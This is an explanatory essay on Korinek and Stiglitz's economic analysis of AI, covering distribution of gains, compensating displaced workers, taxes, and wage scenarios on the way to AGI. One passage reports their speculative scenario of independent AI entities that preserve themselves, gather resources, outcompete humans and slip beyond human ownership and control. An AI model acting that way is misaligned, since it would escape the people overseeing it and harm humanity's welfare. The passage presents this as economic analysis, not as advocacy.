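# Korinek and Stiglitz on AI, Income Distribution and Unemployment

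## When does a new technology leave everyone better off?

The economics of automation studies what happens to wages, jobs and wealth when machines take over people's work. Anton Korinek, then at Johns Hopkins University, and Joseph Stiglitz of Columbia University, a co-winner of the 2001 Nobel prize in economics, applied it to artificial intelligence (AI) in a paper for a conference in Toronto in September 2017. The National Bureau of Economic Research published the paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, as a working paper that December. A revised version appeared in 2019 as a chapter of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb.

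Korinek and Stiglitz argue that the main economic challenge of AI is the distribution of income. Better technology lets an economy produce more, so in principle it could make everyone richer. They think economists should not stop there, but should also explain how the gains would reach the people whose wages fall.

Korinek and Stiglitz ask whether a new technology is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. New technology often fails this standard just by changing prices. If software reads scans more cheaply than a radiologist, the radiologist's pay drops, though nobody has broken a contract or damaged any property. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, a gain or loss that one party's action causes others by changing prices or wages.

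Whether workers as a group lose depends on the kind of innovation. In 1932 the economist John Hicks called an innovation labor-saving if it reduces the demand for labor at a given wage. Worker-augmenting progress makes people more productive and raises the demand for them. Korinek and Stiglitz agreed that most AI would complement at least some jobs, such as those of the people who apply it to problems, but on balance they expected it to be labor-saving. Earlier automation, first of physical work and then of routine data processing, had always left large areas that only humans could handle, but AI that came close to general human intelligence might leave none. They also cited an estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk, and listed fields where they thought machines had already overtaken people, including underwriting, paralegal work and, prematurely for 2017, driving. Their view is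 more an informed expectation than a finding, and their formal models assume that machines replace workers.

How well off workers are depends on what their pay can buy as well as how much they earn. Tyler Cowen, the discussant for Korinek and Stiglitz's paper at the conference, pointed out in *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that someone who loses income to a robot gets some of it back as a consumer if automation makes goods cheap.

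### Five cases

In a hypothetical two-person economy, a worker and an innovator each earn 50 in real terms. After an innovation, the worker earns 40 and the innovator earns 80. Total income has risen from 100 to 120, but the worker is poorer.

Korinek and Stiglitz use a curve called the Pareto frontier to show the highest welfare entrepreneurs can have at each level of workers' welfare. They make five observations about how an innovation affects this frontier and whether the economy ends up inside it or at a particular point on it.

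Korinek and Stiglitz begin with an ideal world in which two people can buy insurance before either knows who will be the worker and who the innovator, behind what the philosopher John Rawls called the "veil of ignorance". Each faces an even chance of 40 or 80, and anyone who dislikes risk would rather have the average for certain, so they agree to pool their incomes and each ends up with 60. The frontier has moved outward and the economy ends up at a point on it where both have gained, so neither has a reason to oppose the innovation. In 2017 Korinek and Stiglitz wrote that insurance would leave a worker's net income unaffected, which in this example would mean 50. In the 2019 chapter, workers share the gains instead.

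If there is no insurance but the government can move money at no cost, the frontier still moves outward, since any division of the 120 is possible. Every division that gives the worker between 50 and 70 is a Pareto improvement. Without transfers, however, the market outcome stays at 40 and 80. Even those figures depend on patent law, competition policy and the tax code, which is why Korinek and Stiglitz avoid calling the outcome a competitive market equilibrium.

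The two-person model also leaves out differences among workers. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), AI is modeled as raising the wages of workers it complements and lowering the wages of those it replaces, so the compensating transfer goes from the first group to the second. Korinek and Stiglitz concede that a strict Pareto improvement is very hard to find if every individual counts, because even an entrepreneur may lose to a rival's invention. They therefore apply the test to broad groups.

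Real transfers cost something. Taxes take money to collect and may discourage effort, so suppose that a share λ of every transferred dollar disappears on the way. The innovator can give up at most 30 before falling below the original 50, and the worker needs 10 to get back to 50. Compensation is possible if

30 × (1 − λ) ≥ 10, that is, if λ ≤ 2/3.

If half of each dollar transferred is lost, the innovator gives 20, the worker receives 10, and they finish with 60 and 50. If two thirds is lost, both end up back at 50 and neither gains from the innovation. If three quarters is lost, transferring the innovator's entire gain of 30 gives the worker only 7.5, so at least one of them must end up worse off than before. On the diagram, the new frontier then passes inside the old one near the starting point but still extends beyond it elsewhere. Korinek and Stiglitz hesitated to call such a change an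 "innovation" and added that it may lower overall welfare if society cares enough about inequality.

The MIT economists Costinot and Werning found in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* that technological progress is always welcome, even when the government has only limited tax instruments. This seems to contradict Korinek and Stiglitz, but Costinot and Werning assume that the government uses those instruments as well as it can. A harmful machine poses little threat if the government can tax it out of use. Korinek and Stiglitz describe workers under whatever taxes and institutions happen to exist. And even if overall welfare rises, a worker can still be stuck at 47.5.

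In a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz noted that domestic policy can compensate losers only if the winners live in the same country. If a technology undermines a whole nation's comparative advantage, its government has no winners at home to tax.

The fourth observation is that where markets already work badly, an innovation can move the frontier inward, so that even costless redistribution cannot leave everyone as well off as before. Korinek and Stiglitz used a 1984 result about trade by David Newbery and Stiglitz, which they interpreted as a case of better transport. Before two regions trade, a bad harvest raises the local price, which steadies farmers' incomes. Once goods move freely, the price stops following the local harvest. Farmers who cannot insure themselves switch to safer crops, the risky crop becomes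 scarcer, and both farmers and consumers lose. Korinek and Stiglitz gave a similar account of farm productivity and the Great Depression, and suspected that some financial inventions, such as credit default swaps, had helped to cause the 2008 crisis. They did not think this case necessarily described AI.

The last observation is that markets don't necessarily choose innovations that benefit society. The first welfare theorem holds that, under ideal conditions, competitive markets reach an outcome in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. But the theorem takes technology as given. No equivalent theorem covers the choice of technology, because an innovator's private return can differ from the return to society, and part of it may be profit taken from someone else. Suppose the innovation in the example had left the innovator with 75 and the worker with 15.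 The innovator would still go ahead, although total income would have fallen from 100 to 90, too little to restore both to 50. Korinek and Stiglitz suggested high-frequency trading as a possible real-world case. They doubted that most AI innovation was like this, but the possibility gives governments a reason to influence the direction of research, for example toward inventions that save less labor.

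It is hard to tell which case an economy is in, because we observe only that some people gained and others lost. Korinek and Stiglitz presumed that none of the idealized conditions holds exactly. They still thought a Pareto improvement was fairly likely to be possible, because a society can change its patent rules, competition policy and taxes together, which gives it more ways to shift income than it has under any single set of rules.

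### Efficiency or charity?

The insurance case is unrealistic, but it supports an argument for redistribution. If a perfect market would have moved money from innovators to displaced workers, a government that moves it is providing what the real market failed to provide. On this view, compensation is a matter of efficiency. Korinek and Stiglitz argued that opponents of redistribution who appeal to the free market judge only after everyone knows who won, and overlook what an ideal market would have done beforehand. In slides they presented in 2018, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, they challenged people who believe in efficient allocations to welcome policies that imitate the missing markets.

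Markets for insurance against AI are missing partly because people do not live long enough. To be cheap, the insurance would have had to start before anyone took AI seriously, perhaps with a policy bought by a worker's ancestors. Now that the risk is real, the premium would be high. Contracts also have to describe the event they cover, and nobody can describe a machine that hasn't been invented. A policy that paid out for any technology that lowered wages would avoid this problem but create bad incentives. Another obstacle is adverse selection, which arises when one side of a contract knows more about the risk. The natural sellers of this insurance are the people who will gain from AI, and entrepreneurs know far more than workers about what is coming.

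Moral hazard, the weakening of effort that insurance can bring, is the most awkward obstacle for Korinek and Stiglitz because their ideal, the world in which everybody gains, requires full insurance. An innovator who had insured away all returns would have little reason to work. In 2017 they concluded that full insurance "may be infeasible", and in their 2019 chapter they wrote that it "would lead to stagnation". They reconciled this with their ideal in 2019 by assuming that ideal risk markets have no bad effects on incentives, but nobody could actually run such markets.

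An economist could object that a missing market does not prove a government can do better, since the government may face the same obstacle as the market. In *Trade and Insurance with Adverse Selection*, Avinash Dixit (1989) studied an economy in which people know their own chances of success in a risky trade but others do not. Earlier work had assumed there was no insurance market and found that tariffs could substitute for one. When Dixit modelled the hidden information that undermines the market, the best policies included no tariffs, and a competitive equilibrium, if one existed, was already as good as the information allowed.

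Korinek and Stiglitz had a partial reply. A tax can be set after an invention arrives, so unlike a contract, it does not need to describe the invention in advance. They also doubted that taxes would weaken incentives much, arguing that Bill Gates would not have worked noticeably less if told in advance that the state would take half of all returns above $10 billion. That is plausible for the very largest fortunes, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary investors. The argument also depends on how people respond to taxes, which the veil of ignorance cannot settle.

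Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to a person with twice the income, a common assumption known as logarithmic utility. In the invented example, someone behind the veil with these preferences would want money moved from the innovator at 80 to the worker at 40 only if at least half of it arrived. If between half and two thirds of the money is lost along the way, the worker can still be made whole, but the insurance argument no longer supports any transfer. More cautious people would accept larger losses. A government may therefore have to choose between efficient compensation and making sure nobody loses.

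A deeper, philosophical objection is that nobody signed this insurance contract, so it should not bind anyone. Ronald Dworkin raised this objection in *The Original Position* in 1973 against Rawls, who had derived principles of justice from what people would agree to behind the veil. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If someone would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable, they do not have to hand it over for $100 on Wednesday. Dworkin's racing example fits innovators even better. Before the race, someone with a ticket on a longshot may benefit from selling it for twice what it cost, but that does not make it fair to take the ticket at that price when the horse is about to win.

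Dworkin did allow such imagined agreements one use. If a poker deck turns out to be a card short, saying that everyone would have agreed to throw in the hand is a way of pointing out that throwing it in is fair. The argument depends on that fairness, not on the imagined agreement. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore have a good answer to opponents who appeal to market efficiency, because those opponents have already accepted the standard. An innovator who claims a right to the gains from AI has not accepted it, so answering that claim requires a separate argument about fairness. Korinek and Stiglitz begin one elsewhere in the paper, when they observe that AI grew out of publicly funded research.

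### Why the losers resist

Without compensation, the worker in the example earns 40 with the innovation and 50 without it, so it makes sense for the worker to oppose it. Korinek and Stiglitz likewise called Luddism, the movement against textile machinery in England in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, a rational response for workers who lose from automation and are not compensated enough. Stiglitz had been making this case for some time. Hirst (2014), in *Does technological innovation increase unemployment?*, summed up an earlier version as the message that the Luddites were right.

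The worker's choice is rational but wasteful, because the pair would give up 20 of extra income. The same waste appears in the financial market model in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). Investors buy AI stocks as partial insurance against AI displacing their consumption, but some AI equity is not for sale to them. Because their insurance is incomplete, cautious households may inefficiently block AI development. Government transfers are normally wasteful in the model, but they can work in this case if AI brings enough growth to outweigh their cost.

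Innovators therefore have a selfish reason to share their gains, at least where workers are the majority of voters. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* models a democracy with a worker majority, in which the winning policy taxes capital more heavily than labor in the long run and passes the difference to workers. Restoring the worker to exactly 50 might not prevent conflict, though. Korinek and Stiglitz compared the bargain to the ultimatum game, an experiment in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. People often reject offers they find unfair, even at a cost to themselves.

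Innovators face a collective action problem because they do not decide as a group. Each one adds little to inequality across the economy, and each would bear the full cost of their own generosity while all innovators shared the benefit of a public less hostile to technology. Korinek and Stiglitz observed that innovators often work instead on gaining market power and avoiding taxes, which lowers workers' real incomes further. They also observed that some campaign for a smaller state, with less to spend on the people whom innovation hurts.

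Korinek and Stiglitz argue that a promise from innovators to share their gains later, once they are rich enough, would not be very credible. They grant that wealth may have eventually trickled down to workers in the Industrial Revolution, when wages rose after workers acquired more education at public expense. But employers then needed educated workers, so they had an interest in supporting the schools. That interest may disappear once machines are smart enough.

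## Who gains when machines replace workers, and can the losers be compensated?

The example that left the worker with 40 and the innovator with 80 took the loss and the gain as given. Korinek and Stiglitz trace such changes to the surplus innovators earn from their inventions and to the effect of those inventions on what other people's labor and property are worth.

### Innovator rents

Knowledge is non-rival, meaning any number of people can use it at once without using it up. If one hospital runs a program that reads scans, every other hospital can run it too. But knowledge is also excludable, because an owner can keep it secret or patent it and charge for access. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that in an ideal world the public would pay for research and give away the results, as it did with the internet. In practice, private firms are often better at inventing, and they expect a return.

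Only part of that return is innovator rent, which is what innovators earn beyond the cost of innovating. These rents last only if something keeps competitors out, such as a shortage of people with the skill to do the work or the threat of a price war. For example, a company might spend $1 billion developing a program that costs almost nothing to copy. If a rival spent the same amount on an equally good program, the first company would cut its price to nearly zero and the rival would never recover its money. So the rival stays out, and the first company keeps its monopoly.

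If enough equally skilled people can enter, competition removes the rents on average, but outcomes remain unequal. If 100 start-ups each spend $10 million and one of them wins $1 billion, the group breaks even, but the winner is $990 million ahead and the other 99 have each lost $10 million. Korinek and Stiglitz thought that payoffs in new technologies were becoming more lopsided in this way.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, would call the winner's $990 million a quasi-rent, a return on a risky investment made earlier, although it looks like a true rent. A tax on a true rent discourages nobody, since the owner would have gone ahead for less, but a tax that took most of the $990 million and refunded nothing to the 99 losers would keep start-ups from trying.

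We cannot infer rents from an AI company's revenue. A company that takes in $20 billion and spends $25 billion on chips, electricity and research earns no rent that year, however fast its sales are growing. But it may be spending now to secure a monopoly later, so we would have to compare its income over many years with all its costs, including the return its investors needed for bearing the risk. The rents may also go to its suppliers. Korinek and Lockwood note that producers of computing hardware may earn monopoly profits, which a government could tax without taxing the companies that use the hardware. A chipmaker's profit margin is therefore better evidence of rents than an AI developer's sales, though part of the margin pays for past research.

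### The machine-labor model

Workers can lose even if innovators earn no rents at all. Korinek and Stiglitz show this with a model of worker-replacing progress, in which machine labor M can stand in fully for human labor H. Together with capital K, such as buildings and ordinary equipment, they produce output Y:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Doubling every input doubles output, and competition pays each input its marginal product, which is what one more unit of it would add. If F_L is the marginal product of labor and F_K that of capital, these payments use up all of output:

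(H + M) × F_L + K × F_K = Y

Now add one small unit of machine labor. Output rises by F_L, but F_L is also what the new machine earns. Nothing is left over for anyone else, so whatever existing capital gains, existing labor must lose. Differentiating both sides with respect to M and canceling F_L gives the same result:

(H + M) × F_LL + K × F_KL = 0

The first term is the fall in the earnings of existing labor, and the second is the rise in capital income. Labor has become more plentiful, which makes capital relatively scarce.

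For example, if output is Y = √(K(H + M)) and K = H = 100, labor and capital each receive half of it.

| | Output | Human pay | Machine earnings | Capital income | Human share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine labor | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| 44 units of machine labor | 120 | 41.7 | 18.3 | 60 | 35% |
| Capital also grows to 144 | 144 | 50 | 22 | 72 | 35% |

When the first machine arrives, the 100 workers lose about 0.25 in total and capital gains about 0.25. By the time all 44 machines have arrived, capital has gained 10 but the workers have lost only 8.3. The other 1.7 of capital's gain comes from the earlier machines, whose earnings fell as later ones arrived.

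In the last row, investors have responded to the higher return by building more capital, and human pay is back to 50, but the human share of output has not recovered. Korinek and Stiglitz reason that if people can reproduce both capital and machine labor cheaply enough, the economy can keep growing just by adding more of each, while pay stays flat and the human share falls toward zero. They thought this "would not be too bad for workers" who care only about their absolute income. But pay could be slow to recover, because they cite work by Andrew Berg and colleagues suggesting that capital may take decades to adjust after a major labor-saving technology. Pay does not recover if production depends on something that nobody can reproduce, such as land.

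### Paying the workers back

In the second row of the table, owners of existing capital receive a windfall of 10. A tax of 8.3 on that windfall would restore workers to 50 and still leave the owners better off. Workers can be compensated in this way for any amount of machine labor in the model, because owners always gain at least as much as workers lose. The tax doesn't discourage investment, because the capital already exists.

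Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that it is difficult to tell existing capital from new capital. If the tax falls on both, investors will build less of the new capital that workers need for their pay to recover. Investors may also expect a government that has taxed one windfall to tax the next. Korinek and Lockwood leave direct taxes on existing capital out of their policy analysis partly because of this problem.

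Wage subsidies would let the government pay workers directly. In the example, a 20 percent subsidy would bring pay back to 50. If people work the same hours whatever they earn, as in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, taxing some wages to subsidize others wastes nothing. But the subsidy has to grow as market pay falls, and taxes on wages become a poor way to finance it. Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest higher minimum wages where employers have too much bargaining power. That would backfire in their machine-labor model, where no employer would pay a person more than the cost of an equally good machine. Higher public spending on education or health care would raise the demand for workers without this problem, but it also needs tax revenue.

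Korinek and Stiglitz mention a proposal to give workers shares in companies, so that they gain when shareholders do. How well this works depends on when workers get the shares. If they receive them after the machines arrive, 14 percent of the existing capital is enough to restore their income to 50. If they already owned shares, only the increase in their dividends would offset the pay cut, and they would need to own 83 percent of the existing capital. Shares in the machines would protect workers better, but a worker may not know in advance which company will make the machines.

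Workers can also gain through lower prices, and antitrust policy helps by making it harder for innovators to charge monopoly prices. Cowen argued that prices could fall far because software is expensive to develop but almost free to copy. He gave the example of cheap mobile phones in Africa, which improved life and business but displaced few local workers because Africa did little of the manufacturing. He added that expensive hardware could limit the fall in prices.

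The machine-labor model has only one good, and pay is in units of that good, so the fall to 41.7 already accounts for cheaper production. Cowen's argument matters when there are many goods and workers spend heavily on those that become cheaper. If a worker's pay falls by a sixth and AI lowers the price of half of what the worker buys, those prices have to fall by a third to make up the loss. Korinek and Stiglitz also pointed out that lower prices mostly benefit people with money to spend. They thought low-skilled workers might gain more from programs paid for by high taxes on rents.

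Public research would let the government keep the returns or give the invention away. But if private firms are better at a particular kind of invention, moving that work into public laboratories could mean fewer inventions to share.

### Patents and a capital tax

Korinek and Stiglitz also model a government that cannot simply transfer money from innovators to workers. It can choose how long patents last and how heavily to tax capital. Longer patents encourage people to invent machines that replace workers, and they also delay the fall in prices that comes when a patent expires. The government pays the revenue from the capital tax to workers, so if the workforce is one unit and the tax rate is τ, a worker's income is

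I = w + τK(τ)

where w is the wage and K(τ) is the amount of capital that investors supply at that tax rate. Starting from no patents, the government can introduce some protection and raise the tax just enough to keep workers whole, as long as the supply of capital does not respond too strongly.

The earlier example shows why that condition matters. With 44 units of machine labor and 100 units of capital, a tax of about 0.08 on each unit of capital raises the 8.3 that workers need. But if the tax drives away a tenth of the capital, workers and machines have less to work with, and human pay falls further, to 39.5. The government must then raise 10.5 from 90 units, which takes a tax of about 0.12 on each, and the higher tax may drive away still more capital.

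A second version of the model adds growth. Longer patents speed up growth but give innovators a larger share of output. Korinek and Stiglitz approximate the present value of workers' income as

(1 − i)(1 − (1 − τ)b) / (r − g)

where i is the share of output invested, b is the innovators' share of the rest before tax, r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. With no patents, no growth and a discount rate of 5 percent, workers' income is worth 20 times the first year's output. Say that patents give innovators a tenth of what is left after investment. If growth rises to 1 percent and investment takes 5 percent of output, the figure rises to 21.4, so workers gain. If growth reaches only half a percent, with half as much investment, it falls to 19.5. Taxing away half of the innovators' share would then raise it to 20.6, provided the tax did not slow growth.

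Patents therefore help workers only if they raise growth enough to make up for the innovators' larger share. (In the 2017 working paper, this condition is reversed, apparently by mistake.) Ending a patent may not end a monopoly, because the owner of a product that becomes more useful as more people use it may stay dominant. In that case, Korinek and Stiglitz would tax the monopoly profits.

### Choosing which machines to build

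All these remedies take the invention as given. In *Steering Technological Progress* (March 2026), Korinek and Stiglitz ask instead which inventions a society should encourage. In their framework, an innovation is better for workers if it complements labor, if it helps relatively poor workers, and if labor is a large share of the cost of the goods involved. In 2022 slides for the same project, they contrasted Google Maps, which had let millions of people earn money as drivers, with Google's driverless cars, which threatened to put millions of drivers out of work.

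Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in a draft of *Steering Technological Progress*, imagined a planner who cannot transfer money but can influence technology through a tax t:

t = −F_ℓA × E[ℓ(u′ − ū′)]

Here F_ℓA is the effect of the technology on what a factor such as labor earns, ℓ is how much of that factor a person owns, u′ − ū′ is how much more an extra dollar is worth to that person than to the average person, and E is the average over everyone. If the technology raises the pay of people who need the money more than most, t is negative, meaning a subsidy.

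One application of the 2021 model is deciding how many tasks to automate. In an economy with 50 units of capital and 50 of labor, capital performs some share of the tasks and workers perform the rest. Each group's share of output equals its share of tasks. Output peaks at 100 when capital performs 50 percent of tasks, the level a free market would produce. Cutting automation to 40 percent lowers output only to 98 and raises workers' income from 50 to 58.8. Cutting it again to 30 percent lowers output to 92.1 and raises workers' income only to 64.5. Each further cut of the same size reduces output by more than the last.

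It can be hard to tell which inventions will help workers. Korinek and Stiglitz favor intelligent assistants, such as glasses that guide a less-skilled worker through a complicated repair. But if each worker can do twice as much and customers want only slightly more work done, employers need fewer workers. Korinek and Stiglitz thought something like this had happened in ride-sharing, where better matching let drivers complete more trips in the same time. Companies may also choose technology that hurts workers. In another part of the 2021 model, firms choose less efficient methods because these make workers easier to replace and so weaken their bargaining power.

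According to the 2026 paper, steering technology becomes more valuable as technology devalues labor, but only up to a threshold, after which it becomes less valuable. The 2021 tax formula suggests why. As workers become poorer, an extra dollar means more to them, so it is worth giving up more output to raise their pay. But as labor becomes less important in production, changing the technology does less to raise pay.

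Suppose steering the economy toward a different technology raises pay by a tenth but lowers output by 2 percent, while half of any money the government transfers is wasted. If workers earn 50 out of 100, steering gives them 5 and costs the economy 2. Transferring the same amount to them would waste 5, so steering is better. If they earn only 5 out of 200, steering gives them 0.5 and costs 4, while a transfer would waste only 0.5, so the transfer is better. As workers' share of output falls, a society with an efficient safety net should switch to transfers sooner. Korinek and Stiglitz add that as labor loses its economic value, steering should aim more at human well-being than at productivity.

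In an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek concluded that governments should steer AI now and use the time to build other ways of distributing income. He suggested lower taxes on labor, public research grants that take account of effects on workers, and a say for workers in which technologies their employers adopt. For later, he proposed a universal income that starts small and grows automatically with income from sources other than labor.

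### What would governments tax?

A universal income needs a source of revenue that survives the decline of wages. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on labor could raise, as a share of output:

s / (1 + εs)

where s is labor's share of output and ε measures how strongly people's hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5 and labor earns 60 percent of output, the maximum is 46 percent. If labor earns 20 percent, it is 18 percent, even with a tax rate of 91 percent. US taxes now raise about 25 percent of output.

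Their main replacement is a tax on consumption. A constant rate does not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. The tax also avoids having to distinguish old capital from new, since owners pay when they spend their wealth, wherever it came from. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States could raise all its current revenue with a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent. If the government shares out the proceeds equally, people who spend little receive more than they pay. The practical limits are evasion and the time people would waste doing things for themselves to avoid taxed purchases.

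Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax AI services when households buy them, but not the robots and computers that businesses use in production, because taxing those would discourage investment. The 2026 steering paper treats robot taxes as one way to influence technology. The two positions are compatible because Korinek and Lockwood consider only how to raise revenue, and a robot tax may protect some jobs even if it is a poor source of revenue.

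A consumption tax fails if the owners of AI reinvest almost everything instead of spending it, or if autonomous AI systems use the resources for their own purposes. In these cases, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing AI capital directly. A higher tax gives people more to consume now but leaves less capital to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. The best rate rises to about 11 percent with fast-growing capital and a different assumption about how willing people are to postpone consumption.

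Such a government would handle a very large share of national income, which Cowen doubted was compatible with Western democracy. He compared it to Brunei and Qatar, where the state distributes oil and gas wealth and foreigners do much of the work, as robots might elsewhere. In his view, rulers who control the money can buy off potential opponents, and the middle class is too weak to check the government. He suggested giving everyone some land, a grant at birth or shares in a national investment fund, which could buy a lot if AI made goods very cheap. Korinek and Lockwood also favor spreading ownership of AI companies before wages collapse, partly because nobody knows how far AI will go. But a dividend cannot replace everything people get from a job. Cowen thought governments might have to redistribute status as well as money, and that jobs created just to keep people busy could lower a person's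 status if the work was visibly unnecessary.

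## Could advanced AI push wages down for good?

In the machine-labor model, wages do not recover if production depends on an input in fixed supply, such as land. Korinek and Stiglitz call this the "return of scarcity". Machine labor ends the shortage of workers that limited output, so the economy grows until another input runs short. The owners of that input then receive the gains, and real wages fall.

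Suppose labor earns 60 percent of output, capital 30 percent and land 10 percent, and these shares do not change. If capital and labor (human plus machine) both grow tenfold on the same land, output grows only about eightfold, and the wage falls by about 21 percent:

new wage ÷ old wage = 10^0.9 ÷ 10 = 10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79

If output starts at 100 with people doing all the work, human pay falls from 60 to about 48, while landowners' income rises from 10 to about 79. A tax of one fifth of the landowners' gain would more than cover the workers' loss. The tax would not reduce the supply of land, which is fixed, so Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that everyone can still gain.

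Scarce land can also hurt workers as consumers. Even if their wages buy as many manufactured goods as before, rich owners may take the best places near city centers and leave workers with cheaper housing and longer commutes.

How far wages fall depends on how strict the limit is. In the example, technology that made each acre ten times as productive would cancel the whole loss. Korinek and Stiglitz reason that if land became the main constraint and other inputs could not easily replace it, inventors would look for ways to use less of it. They also note that people use only about 0.1 percent of the energy that the earth receives from the sun, so some limits may be far away.

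### The Malthusian race

For most of history, land was scarce and labor was plentiful. When production improved, the population grew until incomes fell back to subsistence, as Thomas Malthus described in 1798. The Industrial Revolution made labor the scarce input, and wages in advanced countries rose along with output, which has grown about twentyfold since. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, sees no reason for labor to remain the scarce input once machines can do everything people can.

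In the most speculative part of their 2017 paper, Korinek and Stiglitz imagined AI systems that act as independent economic agents, earning income and spending it on making more of themselves. Such a system would probably try to preserve itself, improve itself and gather resources, because these steps help with almost any final goal.

This scenario assumes that humans do not or cannot claim ownership of the AI. Korinek and Stiglitz compare people facing a far superior intelligence to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults. They grant that people might keep control of machines only somewhat smarter than themselves, for example by threatening to switch them off. If people do own the machines, the owners receive the income, and the problem is again how to share it.

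Humans and AI entities both use labor to produce goods, and use goods to produce more of their own kind. The biology of raising children has hardly changed, but AI entities are produced from things like energy, silicon and aluminum, and the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. AI entities are also getting better at producing goods. They therefore outcompete humans in the long run unless humans do something to prevent it.

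At first, most people might notice only prosperity. AI entities would bid mainly for materials that humans have little use for, and humanity as a whole would gain from trading with them, though people without useful skills would already be losing income. Later, humans and AI entities would compete for land and energy, and prices would rise beyond what many people could pay. Korinek and Stiglitz think the human population could then shrink without starvation, because people might decide they could not afford the space and education they wanted for their children.

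The race could also begin among humans if technology can raise intelligence and the rich buy it first. They may become orders of magnitude more productive than everyone else, and each of them would have a strong reason to keep buying for fear of being overtaken. Korinek and Stiglitz compare access to enhancement with access to healthcare, which some countries treat as a right and others allocate more by ability to pay. Without wider access, the enhanced could in effect become a separate species, and ordinary people would compete with them for resources as they would with independent AI.

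Korinek and Stiglitz propose giving humans claims on scarce resources that they are not allowed to sell. A family that owns the land it lives on doesn't suffer when land prices rise. But many families would be tempted to sell, because AI entities could earn more from the land and so offer more for it. Energy gets used up, so people would need a permanent right to a supply, or an income that rises with its price. The result would be a kind of human "reservation" in a world dominated by AI.

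These claims would need enforcement, and an AI too powerful for people to own might not respect their land titles. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge in a footnote that they assume it would. Their remedy therefore suits a case in which AI systems are independent but still obey human law.

### Automation against capital

Wages could fall sharply even if people own every machine and no resource is fixed. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing a machine needs for each one. Machines can do every task below a level of complexity that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of one holds back the rest.

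Automation then affects wages in two opposite ways. It raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. Call the automated share of tasks Φ, the amount of capital K and the amount of labor L. Each automated task gets K/Φ units of capital, and each human task gets L/(1 − Φ) units of labor. Labor is scarcer than capital until these two amounts are equal, which happens when

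Φ = (K/L) / (1 + K/L)

If there is as much capital as labor, this threshold is 50 percent of tasks. If there is ten times as much capital as labor, it is 91 percent. The next table uses K = L = 1 and σ = 0.5, where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another.

| Automated share of tasks | Output | Wage | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 1.47 | 1.38 | 0.09 |
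| 30% | 1.72 | 1.46 | 0.27 |
| 40% | 1.92 | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Wages peak when machines can do about 30 percent of tasks. After 50 percent, further automation changes nothing unless capital grows too, because machines are then as scarce as workers. With ten times as much capital as labor and a σ of 0.2, wages rise for longer, until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, and then fall more suddenly, by about 85 percent.

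In these examples the amount of capital is fixed. When investors add more, the threshold rises and labor becomes scarcer again, so wages depend on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate this race in four scenarios:

- Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and there are always some left. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages roughly keep pace.
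- Machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete.
- Machines can do everything after five years. Wages collapse after about three.
- A burst of automation makes wages collapse, but some tasks remain too hard for machines. Capital catches up, and wages start to rise again around year nine.

The dates for AGI are inputs to the model. Korinek and Suh took them from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

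A "collapse" here means that the wage falls to the return on capital, which is what a machine earns for the same work. In the simulations, the wage falls from about 1.40 to 0.50, a loss of nearly two thirds. The model does not include a subsistence level, so the lower wage is not necessarily too little to live on. The typical household does not become poorer, because it also owns capital and output eventually grows by 18 percent a year. But someone who lived only on wages would get none of that growth.

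If some tasks always remain, the outcome depends on speed. In this calibration, wages stagnate in the long run if machines take over more than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year. This matches the growth rate after AGI because capital cannot grow faster than that in the long run, so it never catches up with faster automation. The limit is

(A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.18

where A is productivity, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, δ is the rate at which capital wears out and η is how strongly people prefer steady consumption. If A were 0.3, the limit would be only 8 percent. Nobody has observed a fully automated economy, so the 18 percent is better read as an illustration than as a safe speed. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which looks at the coming decade, note that published estimates of AI's effect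 on productivity differ by orders of magnitude.

### Resources, research and reserved jobs

Even in the gradual scenario, wages eventually fall if production needs a fixed resource. When Korinek and Suh add one that earns 10 percent of output, wages peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarcer than capital after about 25. The resource limits how much capital is worth building, so automation eventually outpaces capital accumulation, however slowly it proceeds. The wage then settles at ρ + δ, which is 0.14 with the values above, instead of 0.50. This version leaves out technology that would make better use of the resource.

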